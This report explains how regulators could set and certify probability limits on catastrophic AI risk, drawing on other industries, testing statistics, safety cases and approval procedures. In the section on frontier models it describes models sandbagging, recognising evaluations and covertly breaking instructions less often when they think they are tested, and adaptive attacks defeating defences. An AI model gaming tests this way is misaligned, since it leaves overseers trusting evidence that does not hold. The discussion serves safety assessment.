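| Civil aviation | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | Each type of failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing |
| US nuclear power | About 1 in 2 million per year | Prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person living near the plant |
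| US nuclear power | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Serious damage to the reactor core |
| British workplace safety | 1 in 1,000 per year | Death of a worker |
| British workplace safety | 1 in 10,000 per year | Death of a member of the public |
| British workplace safety | 1 in 5,000 per year | A single accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people |

Regulators derived aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour from accident statistics. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion. The limit therefore depends partly on a convenient round number, and it doesn't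 describe the risk of the whole flight.

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, which gives the 1 in 2 million in the table. The limit on core damage is a working target that engineers can check more easily, so its role is similar to that of a capability threshold.

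Britain's Health and Safety Executive developed its risk limits for nuclear power stations and applied them more widely in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The limit for workers reflects what people in the most dangerous ordinary jobs had tolerated. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because someone else imposes the risk on them. The executive regards a risk of death below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between that level and the limit, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule keeps companies from treating the limit as a target, though critics call it vague.

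A regulator that copied its risk threshold from another industry would have a wide range to choose from. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

### Why the units do not transfer

A flight hour is a natural unit for aviation risk because each one exposes a limited number of people to a similar danger. AI has no obvious equivalent. At one catastrophe per billion requests, a model that answered a billion requests a day would cause about one a day on average. Counting hours of operation doesn't help much either. If 100,000 copies of a model ran all year, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per hour, the expected number would be almost 0.9 a year.

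A yearly limit for each model, or for each developer's models together, avoids this problem. But Koessler and colleagues warn that a 12-month window could leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to make. The regulator also has to specify which dangers the limit covers. US launch regulators once allowed a risk of about 30 in a million for each of three hazards from a rocket, then switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which hardly changed the total. Applying the old figure for one hazard to all three combined would have unintentionally made the rule three times stricter.

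Aviation engineers can also reach very low probabilities of failure by fitting backup systems that are unlikely to fail together. Copies of an AI model share the same weaknesses, so a trick that defeats one copy's safeguards will probably defeat the others, and attackers look for those weaknesses. Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks from the failures their method measures, so it may suit a car's automatic braking but isn't enough to decide whether to release a model that helps people hack.

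Finally, a nuclear regulator can calculate the risk to people within a set distance of a plant, but a model available online can contribute to harm anywhere.

### When the accident could kill everyone

When a single event could kill everyone, limits on individual risk can allow an expected death toll that no regulator would accept from a factory. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people. Each person's risk is then at the level that the British regulator calls broadly acceptable, but the expected number of deaths (the probability multiplied by the death toll) is 8,000 a year. At 1 in 10,000, the British limit for the public, it is 800,000 a year.

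The number of expected deaths is still the same for a small chance of losing everyone as for a steady loss of 8,000 people. Some regulators go further and use an F-N curve, which gives the highest tolerated yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. If F is inversely proportional to N, an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare, so the expected deaths are the same at each point on the curve. A steeper curve requires large accidents to be even rarer.

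The Dutch nuclear limit is an example of a steep curve. Koessler and colleagues report that the yearly probability limit for an accident with 10 × N deaths is 1 in 100,000, divided by N squared. An accident ten times as large must therefore be 100 times as rare. The table compares this rule with a proportional one that starts from the same point.

| Deaths | Proportional limit per year | Dutch limit per year |
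|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 quadrillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 80 trillion | 1 in 64 sextillion |

The last row has no practical use as a limit, because no evidence could establish such a probability. The Dutch regulator wrote its rule for reactor accidents, and it may not hold for a disaster millions of times larger. The direction of the adjustment is easier to defend. After an accident that kills 1,000 people, others can treat the injured, find the cause and rebuild. Extinction would leave nobody to do this and would prevent all later generations from existing.

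A reasonable argument against the extra penalty is that a death in a small accident matters as much to the victim as a death in a large one, and that money spent on preventing rare disasters might save more lives elsewhere. This argument supports counting expected deaths equally, but not the much looser limits that result from looking only at each individual's risk.

### Weighing the risk against the benefit

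All of these limits start from the harm. An economist might object that a decider can't know how much risk to accept without considering the benefits. The economist Charles Jones weighs the two in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction for each year of use. Society chooses how long to use AI before stopping for good.

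An extra year of AI is worth having as long as a 10 per cent rise in consumption outweighs a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. The two balance when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones assumes the ratio is six today, and it rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value.

In Jones's model, if each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (logarithmic utility), society should run AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises about 55-fold and the chance of extinction reaches 33 per cent. If extra consumption loses value faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), society should stop after about four and a half years, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises to about 25 per cent even in the second case, because extra years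 of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption.

The difference between 4 and 33 per cent comes entirely from an assumption about how much people would enjoy being far richer than anyone is now. The 1 per cent yearly risk is also an assumption, and it is 100 times the British limit for the public. The simple model also assumes that waiting does not make AI any safer, that everyone shares in the growth, and that society can stop when it wants to. A real decision-maker can't count on any of these. Jones's model is more useful for showing which beliefs would justify a large risk than for setting a limit.

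The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a more permissive result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die of something. In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it goes well, it cures ageing and disease, and they live for about 1,400 years. Developing it therefore raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400).

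Bostrom's fuller models allow for safety research, a preference for earlier benefits and the possibility that additional years of life are worth less than the first ones. In many versions, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, so he does not conclude that developers should rush ahead whatever the risk. A rough calculation shows why a pause can make sense even on his premises. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so a year's delay deprives roughly that share of people of their chance of a very long life. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 19.4 per cent.

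The result of the simple comparison depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only ten years to the average life, the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 20 per cent. Bostrom also deliberately counts only people who are already alive. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a delay would do them little harm. Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient decides for herself. A young person with 60 healthy years ahead may refuse a gamble that a dying person would gladly take, but with superintelligence they can't choose separately.

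A regulator cannot use either model alone to decide on an ordinary release. Jones and Bostrom ask whether humanity should have the technology at all, while a regulator usually has to decide whether one company may launch one AI system now or in a few months. The benefit at stake is then a few months of access, and a cure for ageing should not be counted unless the delay would postpone it.

Their work does show that a limit which ignores benefits can lead to deaths. The best time to weigh those benefits is when setting the limit. Koessler and colleagues say that benefits should always count at that stage, although some regulators refuse to consider them once a particular activity poses an unacceptable risk. That division seems sensible for AI. A legislature can weigh medical progress against the chance of catastrophe in general terms, and a developer can't then use the promise of a cure to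 get a dangerous model approved.

### What experts think the risk is

A limit is of little use without some idea of the current risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

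The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, and each rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations continue their existing practices and once assuming that they adopt practical, cost-effective safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or human rights.

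Without new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent. With new safeguards, both fell to about 12 per cent. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent.

The 21.5 per cent forecast covers disasters that cause either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, so it is not a forecast of a million deaths alone. Hurricane Katrina did roughly $100 billion in damage. The 24 figures cannot be added together to give an overall risk, because the same disaster could fall under several headings, and the researchers did not ask how likely it was that at least one would happen.

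The experts may also be too pessimistic. They specialise in AI risk and have no tested record as forecasters, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments with estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. Those tournaments asked about much larger disasters, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one case. The two sets of figures therefore do not contradict each other, but the estimates depend heavily on how a disaster is defined.

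Even so, the estimates would have to be very wrong before the risk looked small by the standards of other industries. If the figure for dangerous capabilities were 100 times too high, the chance would still be about 1 in 2,300 a year. Britain regards an industrial accident that kills 50 people as intolerable if the chance of it reaches 1 in 5,000 a year. The comparison is rough, since the AI figure covers a whole technology and includes financial losses, while the British one covers deaths at a single site. But it still gives a government good reason to require safeguards and pay for better estimates.

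The study can also help a regulator decide which dangers to examine first, and the drop between the two scenarios suggests that the experts expect ordinary safeguards to reduce risk considerably. It can't show whether a particular model is above or below a limit, because that depends on how much risk the model itself would add, and nobody asked the panel to estimate this.

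## Turn the evidence into a probability bound

A developer that wants approval has to show that its model stays below the limit. The simplest evidence is a long series of tests in which nothing goes wrong. Such a series can support a probability bound, though it can't prove that the model never fails. To give a bound, the developer claims that the true probability of failure is no higher than a given value, and states its confidence level and assumptions.

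### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and each test is an independent random draw from the requests it will meet in use. The model passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester then looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would be a 1 in 20 event:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A bound of one in a million takes three million clean tests, and one in a billion takes three billion. If the model fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so a bound of one in a million takes 4.7 million tests.

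The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that this model's true rate is below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the first test.

Testers can't wait for catastrophes and count them, so they count failures at an earlier step, such as a safeguard letting through a request for help with an attack. They then need a risk model, like the one for hospitals in the previous section, to estimate deaths from those failures. They also have to detect the failures. If an automatic grader misses 40 per cent of them, three million tests with no recorded failures support a bound of only 1 in 600,000.

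### A limit that engineers already knew

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight program that may have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this limit would fail about once in 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

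Repairing faults as they are found doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers had removed six bugs from a program. On that trend, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, where the wait falls to 16 days because the system receives only one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. Language models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and send them millions of test requests. Testing can therefore establish a failure bound of one in a million per request, but whether that is tolerable depends on how many requests the model answers and what each failure leads to.

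Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit by a different argument. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first watch the program run that long without failing.

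A developer might instead point to its good record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe releases, the chance that the next one is unsafe is still 1 in 12. The formula assumes that the eleventh model resembles the first ten, which is optimistic when each new model can do things its predecessors couldn't.

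They were also sceptical of multiplying the failure rates of separate layers. Two filters that each miss one attack in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their failures were independent. But an input that is difficult for one program tends to be difficult for another, even if different teams wrote the two programs. If the second filter misses a tenth of the attacks that get past the first, the pair misses one in 10,000.

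### What prior knowledge can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how the developer built it, how similar systems have behaved and what an inspection of the design found. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it after each test. An assessor who has to supply a complete prior may include assumptions that the evidence does not justify.

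Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as a 90 per cent chance that the failure rate is below some value. The method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that no other prior that fits those beliefs can give a lower confidence.

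Suppose, for example, that a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, and the assessor can justify some degree of belief that the rate is below one in 10 million. The least favourable prior puts all the remaining belief just above one in a million, where the system is unacceptable but hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one.

| Prior belief that the rate is below 1 in 10 million | Clean tests needed |
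|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5.7 million |
| 50 per cent | 3.3 million |
| 90 per cent | 830,000 |
| 95 per cent | None |

In the last row, the assessor already has the required confidence before running any tests, so the argument depends entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini found the same thing with a target of a million hours and a test of 1,000 hours. The observer essentially had to believe from the start that the system met the target.

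When prior knowledge is weak, the conservative method requires more evidence than ordinary Bayesian practice. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many clean runs justify about 99 per cent confidence that software will handle its next 46 tasks. With a common prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, the answer was 4,602. When they kept only the probability that this prior assigns to each of three ranges of failure rates, and assumed the worst within each range, the answer rose to 46,861. With one failure on record, the two figures were 9,229 and 52,320. If the assessor's prior evidence is too weak, a single failure makes the claim impossible to support, however many successes follow.

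Driverless cars are the most developed application. Zhao, Robu and colleagues argued in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that prior knowledge could help substantially if a car's design gives strong reasons to expect safety before it goes on the road. Without such reasons, the number of test miles needed is impractical. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compared several statistical methods in a case with 43 recorded deaths. All required a prohibitive number of miles, and the conservative method required 10 to 20 times more than the others.

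A frontier developer would struggle to defend a 90 per cent prior, because nobody can rule out a class of failure by inspecting a model's weights, the way an engineer can by inspecting a simple mechanical lock. A long record with the previous model is also of limited use, because tests support a claim only about the version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes for vehicle software.

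Both the 3/*n* rule and the calculations in the table assume independent tests. If a developer produces a million prompts by rewording 1,000 scenarios, and the model treats each rewording alike, the developer has run closer to 1,000 tests, and the bound is 3 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that an assessor who can't rule out correlation, and has little other evidence, may even have to become less confident in the system as failure-free tests accumulate. A very long series of such tests could mean that the system is reliable, or that the tests keep repeating the same easy conditions and the system is not quite good enough.

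### Certification in two stages

Levy and Perl have turned statistical testing into a full certification scheme. First, a public authority sets the limit and the range of conditions, which for a camera might include a certain amount of glare. Then a tester measures whether the system complies, using two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, that don't need access to the inside of the model.

RoMA examines a single input, such as one photograph of a pedestrian, in four steps.

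1. The tester makes many slightly altered copies of the photograph, all within the permitted range.
2. The system classifies each copy, and RoMA records how much confidence it gives to the most likely wrong answer.
3. RoMA checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it applies a mathematical transformation and checks again.
4. From the fitted curve, it calculates how often the wrong answer's score would cross a set threshold, which counts as a failure.

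The third step allows RoMA to estimate the probability of failures that did not occur in its sample. Suppose the threshold lies six standard deviations above the average score. On a normal curve, a score that high occurs about once in a billion, so a sample of only 1,000 copies could appear to support a very small probability of failure. That estimate depends on the shape of the curve at its extreme, and 1,000 scores show only the middle. If extreme scores are slightly more common than a normal curve predicts, the true failure rate could be many times higher, and the check would probably not detect it.

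gRoMA extends the result from one photograph to a whole category. It draws photographs of pedestrians at random, runs RoMA on each one that the system classifies correctly, and averages the results. It then adds a margin for sampling error, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the average plus the margin is no higher than the authority's limit. Because gRoMA leaves out photographs that the system already gets wrong, an authority would need a separate bound for pedestrians whom the system misses in perfect conditions.

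### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic emergency brake that uses a camera to detect pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among three disturbances: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. Each disturbance has a failure probability and a weight for how often the car encounters it. The sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by its weight, must not exceed the limit. The developer then has a separate target for each disturbance and can tell which one to work on after a failed test.

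They describe the procedure but report no measured failure rate for a real brake. They call the example a proof of concept and leave a full trial to future work.

Such a trial would probably be very hard. Hoeffding's inequality works for any average, including one close to 50 per cent, so it requires more samples than necessary when failures are extremely rare. To reduce the margin to one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence, gRoMA would need over two billion billion photographs. Testing a billion photographs a second would take about 73 years. The limit also applies to an hour of driving, while the test measures failures per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if one misread image could cause an accident, the limit for each image would be about one in 100 trillion.

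RoMA has done well on easier problems. On small networks of about 300 artificial neurons, built to prevent aircraft collisions, its estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact answers. It took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and failed to finish within a day on slightly larger networks. These results are good evidence that RoMA is accurate at the failure rates found in those networks, but they don't show that it stays accurate at a failure rate of one in a billion.

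Levy and Perl acknowledge the scheme's limits. Random sampling can miss a small region of inputs where the system fails badly. A certificate no longer holds if conditions in use move outside the tested range, and a material update requires a new test. Language models are particularly difficult because, even after the transformation, their scores often don't follow a normal curve when the tester introduces typing errors. In one such experiment RoMA still came close, estimating 94.44 per cent against a true value of 94.61. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small for that purpose, but it is 1,700 times a limit of one in a million.

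The scheme could work for a narrow product with a moderate limit, such as a scanner allowed to misread one image in 1,000, as long as deliberate attacks are not the main worry.

### Why frontier models break the assumptions

**Real use differs from the test.** The 3/*n* rule applies only to requests like those in the test. A general-purpose model meets new requests, languages and tools every day, and no one can list them beforehand. Levy and Perl cite 2025 research by Stanovsky and colleagues, which found that minor changes to a prompt's form made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. A developer that tests one wording of each request may therefore learn little about how the model responds to other wordings.

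**Attackers search for failures.** If a model fails on one request in a million, a random user would need about a million tries to see a failure. An attacker who changes the request after each refusal may need only a few hundred. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks.

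A refusal rate per prompt is the wrong figure for a decision about attackers, because an attacker can keep trying. Astra's refusal rate in OpenAI's tests was 91.5 per cent. If each try had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have an 83 per cent chance of getting through at least once in 20 tries, though real tries aren't independent and the company can close an account after the first few. A single forbidden answer is also a long way from a successful attack.

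A better trial is a whole attempt by a skilled team with a fixed amount of time, because we want to bound the chance that such an attempt succeeds. If 30 independent teams each spend two weeks and none gets through, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the chance that another such team would succeed. That bound is weak, and it does not cover better-funded attackers or tricks discovered later.

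**The model may recognise the test.** Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Recognition matters only if it changes behaviour, and there is evidence that it does. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models covertly broke their instructions less often when they reasoned that they were being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use more often.

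Barrett and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test of dangerous capabilities, among the risks developers should manage. It is particularly damaging to a probability bound because, if a model recognises every test and behaves well whenever it does, three billion clean results provide no more evidence than three. Testers can make their tests more realistic and compare the results with behaviour in actual use, but that comparison is only possible after some form of release.

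### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every bound so far depends on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed that when a risk estimate is very low, this possibility can matter more than the estimate itself. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

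A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a developer claims a risk of one in a million, reviewers see a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and catastrophe is 1 per cent likely if it is. The total is:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The risk is about one in 10,000, or 100 times the developer's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so reducing the claimed risk from one in a million to one in a billion would barely lower the total.

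It is not pessimistic to assume a 1 per cent chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if all journals faced the same scrutiny as leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying.

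They suggest judging an argument in three parts: the theory, the model of the particular case and the calculations. For AI, the theory might be that a system which fails a set of hacking tests can't help with serious attacks. The model of the case would be the list of paths to harm, and the calculations would include the code that scored the tests. If reviewers are 95 per cent sure of the theory, 90 per cent sure of the model given the theory, and 99 per cent sure of the calculations, the argument has about an 85 per cent chance of being sound.

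When a risk is estimated at one in a million, the true risk can be much higher but only very slightly lower. The objection that an error could just as easily mean a lower risk is fair for an estimate of 30 per cent, but not for one this small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case from the debate about physics experiments, in which a physicist spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. With an estimate that low, practically all of the risk comes from the possibility that the physicist is wrong.

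Choosing P(X | not A) is harder. A critic of AI could pick a high value and a developer a low one, and neither could prove their choice was right. A reasonable starting point is the risk reviewers would have assigned without seeing the argument, since a flawed argument leaves them roughly where they began. The decision-maker can also try several values. In the example, the total stays below one in 10,000 only if catastrophe is less than about 1 per cent likely when the argument fails.

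A second, independent argument can reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are flawed. The total risk in the example then falls to about two in a million. But two arguments that rely on the same tests or the same theory will often fail together, so a second team that checks the arithmetic helps much less than one that uses different evidence.

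### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts: the objective the system must meet, the argument that it meets it, the evidence for each step, and the scope within which the argument holds. The developer writes the case, and an independent reviewer checks it before it goes to the person who decides. The reviewer should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

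The sample case concerns a model open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in 10 million a year. The developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried, and supports this by asking experts which abilities would be dangerous and testing whether the model has them. The developer also leaves a margin for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and must write a new case when that margin runs out.

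A safety case is useful because reviewers can see which step they doubt. Unlike a list of test scores, it has to explain why the tests are enough. It can also include evidence that has no natural probability, such as an inspection of a company's security.

Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. The objective in their sample also shows that the method is far from supporting very small probabilities. If a catastrophe is 1 per cent likely when the argument is flawed, the chance of a flaw must be below 1 in 100,000 for the total to stay under one in 10 million. No one has that much confidence in a new argument about a new model. The same safety case could reasonably support a claim of one in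 1,000.

### Asking experts

Some figures, such as the number of criminal groups that want to attack a hospital, can't come from tests. Expert elicitation is a formal way to estimate them. An organiser defines the quantity precisely, gives the experts the same evidence, and asks each for a range as well as a best guess. The organiser can also ask questions with known answers to find out whose ranges usually contain the truth, and give those experts' estimates more weight.

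The result can depend heavily on how the organiser combines the answers. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 300, because the highest estimate dominates it. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1 in 10,000. A developer could reduce its reported risk by a factor of more than 30 by choosing the method after seeing the answers, so the organiser should choose the method before collecting them and publish every expert's estimate.

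Elicitation works best for the individual steps of a risk model. Experts can check their guesses about the number of attackers against past cases, but nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using such estimates anyway, because risk managers regularly have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities when they can't avoid a choice. That is right, as long as the decision-maker sees the estimate's full range.

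### A bound over competing hypotheses

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a method for checking each action an AI system is about to take. Several theories of how the world works may fit the same data but differ on whether an action is dangerous. No one knows which theory is true, so they look for a bound on the probability of harm that doesn't depend on knowing.

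Suppose three hypotheses remain after the system has seen its data.

| Hypothesis | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 per cent | 1 in a million |
| B | 9.9 per cent | 1 in 10,000 |
| C | 0.1 per cent | 1 in 10 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis, is about 1 in 9,000. But if C is true, the chance is 1 in 10. A cautious bound is the highest chance of harm under any hypothesis that is still plausible, and the action is blocked if that bound is too high.

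Probability theory gives a cut-off for which hypotheses count as "plausible". If the true hypothesis starts with a probability of 1 per cent, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its probability will never fall below one twentieth of that, or 1 in 2,000, as data come in. In the example, C has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the system can't discard it. The bound is 1 in 10, and the system should not act until it has collected more data.

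This approach accounts for uncertainty about which model of the world is right, and it doesn't require three million clean trials of the same action. But the guarantee holds only if the true hypothesis is on the list and started with a reasonable probability. Nobody can list every hypothesis about a hospital network and its attackers, so a real system would have to approximate the calculation, and the approximation could fail in the cases that matter. "Harm" also needs a definition precise enough to compute. The bound can also be too cautious, because an unlikely but frightening hypothesis may block useful actions. For now, this approach is a research direction, and a developer could not submit it as evidence for a release.

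### What a certificate must state

A bare figure such as "one in a million" is of no use to a decision-maker. The certificate should state:

- the failure it covers, the unit (per request, per attack or per year) and the steps that lead from that failure to harm;
- the bound and its confidence level;
- the version of the model, its safeguards, its tools and its users;
- where the test inputs came from and how closely they resemble real use;
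- the number of trials and failures, including earlier runs, because a developer that repeats a test until the model passes may only have been lucky;
- how many failures the grader is likely to have missed;
- who attacked the model, with what skill and for how long;
- whether the model showed signs of recognising the tests;
- any prior beliefs or expert estimates, and how much the bound depends on them;
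- an independent reviewer's estimate of the chance that the argument is flawed, and of the risk if it is;
- the date or change that ends the certificate's validity.

The hospital example, with an assumed 50 groups that want to attack and a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, shows how a decision-maker could use these entries. If 30 skilled teams have failed to get past the safeguards, the certificate can record with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 10 per cent of similar groups would succeed. The decision-maker should then plan for five of the 50 groups, as in the example, and the model may raise each group's chance of breaking in by up to one percentage point.

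Suppose the reviewer sees a 5 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 per cent yearly chance of disaster if it is. That adds a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, which is half the limit. To stay within the other half, the model can raise each group's chance of a break-in by only about half a percentage point. If the developer's tests can't distinguish an increase of half a point from one of two points, the certificate should state that the evidence does not support a bound below the limit.

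## Take the decision: approve, limit, postpone or refuse

A decision-maker may have a limit and a certificate and still not know what to decide. In the hospital example, the developer's tests could not show that the risk stayed below 1 in 1,000 a year. This doesn't prove the model is dangerous, and the developer still needs an answer.

### The procedure

1. Confirm the scope. The model version, safeguards, tools and users in the application must match those in the certificate. If the developer has since connected the model to a payment system, the tests describe a different deployment and the application goes back.
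2. Compare the bound with the threshold. The decider uses the upper bound, in the same unit as the limit, and adds the reviewer's allowance for a flawed argument.
3. Examine dissent. Anyone who worked on the evidence and disagrees with the recommendation writes down why, and the decider reads it before forming a view.
4. Choose the least restrictive outcome that keeps the risk within the limit.
5. Write the reasons, including the evidence that settled the matter, the objections the decider rejected and what would have changed the answer.
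6. Fix a date for review, and list the events that would bring it forward.

A decision-maker in a hurry is most likely to skip the dissent. An advisory group usually sends up a single recommendation, which doesn't show whether the person who disagreed was a new analyst or the head of the team that tested the model by attacking it. It helps to ask each objector what evidence would change their mind. If the answer is two more weeks of test attacks on one tool, the decision-maker can settle the disagreement with a short delay.

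The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues requires a review when its one-year margin ends. The developer must also write a new case once further training has used more than a tenth of the computing power of the original training. OpenAI also reassesses a model if it plans to publish the model's weights or let customers retrain it, or if a small update brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. The decision should name the person who will watch for these events.

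### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the limit on risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, the best estimate is 1 in 3,000 and the upper bound is 1 in 400. The true risk could be above or below the limit. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, it has failed, but if a regulator has to show that the model is dangerous, the same evidence leads to approval.

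There are good reasons to put the burden on the developer: it knows the model best, controls most of the tests and profits from approval, and a wrong approval may be impossible to reverse. OpenAI's leaders accept the principle. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit, but left open who would enforce this. They want to base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies.

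The main argument against this burden is that it can amount to a ban, because no developer can show that a general-purpose model has only a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster. The decider should therefore state in advance what proof would be enough, such as 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below the limit.

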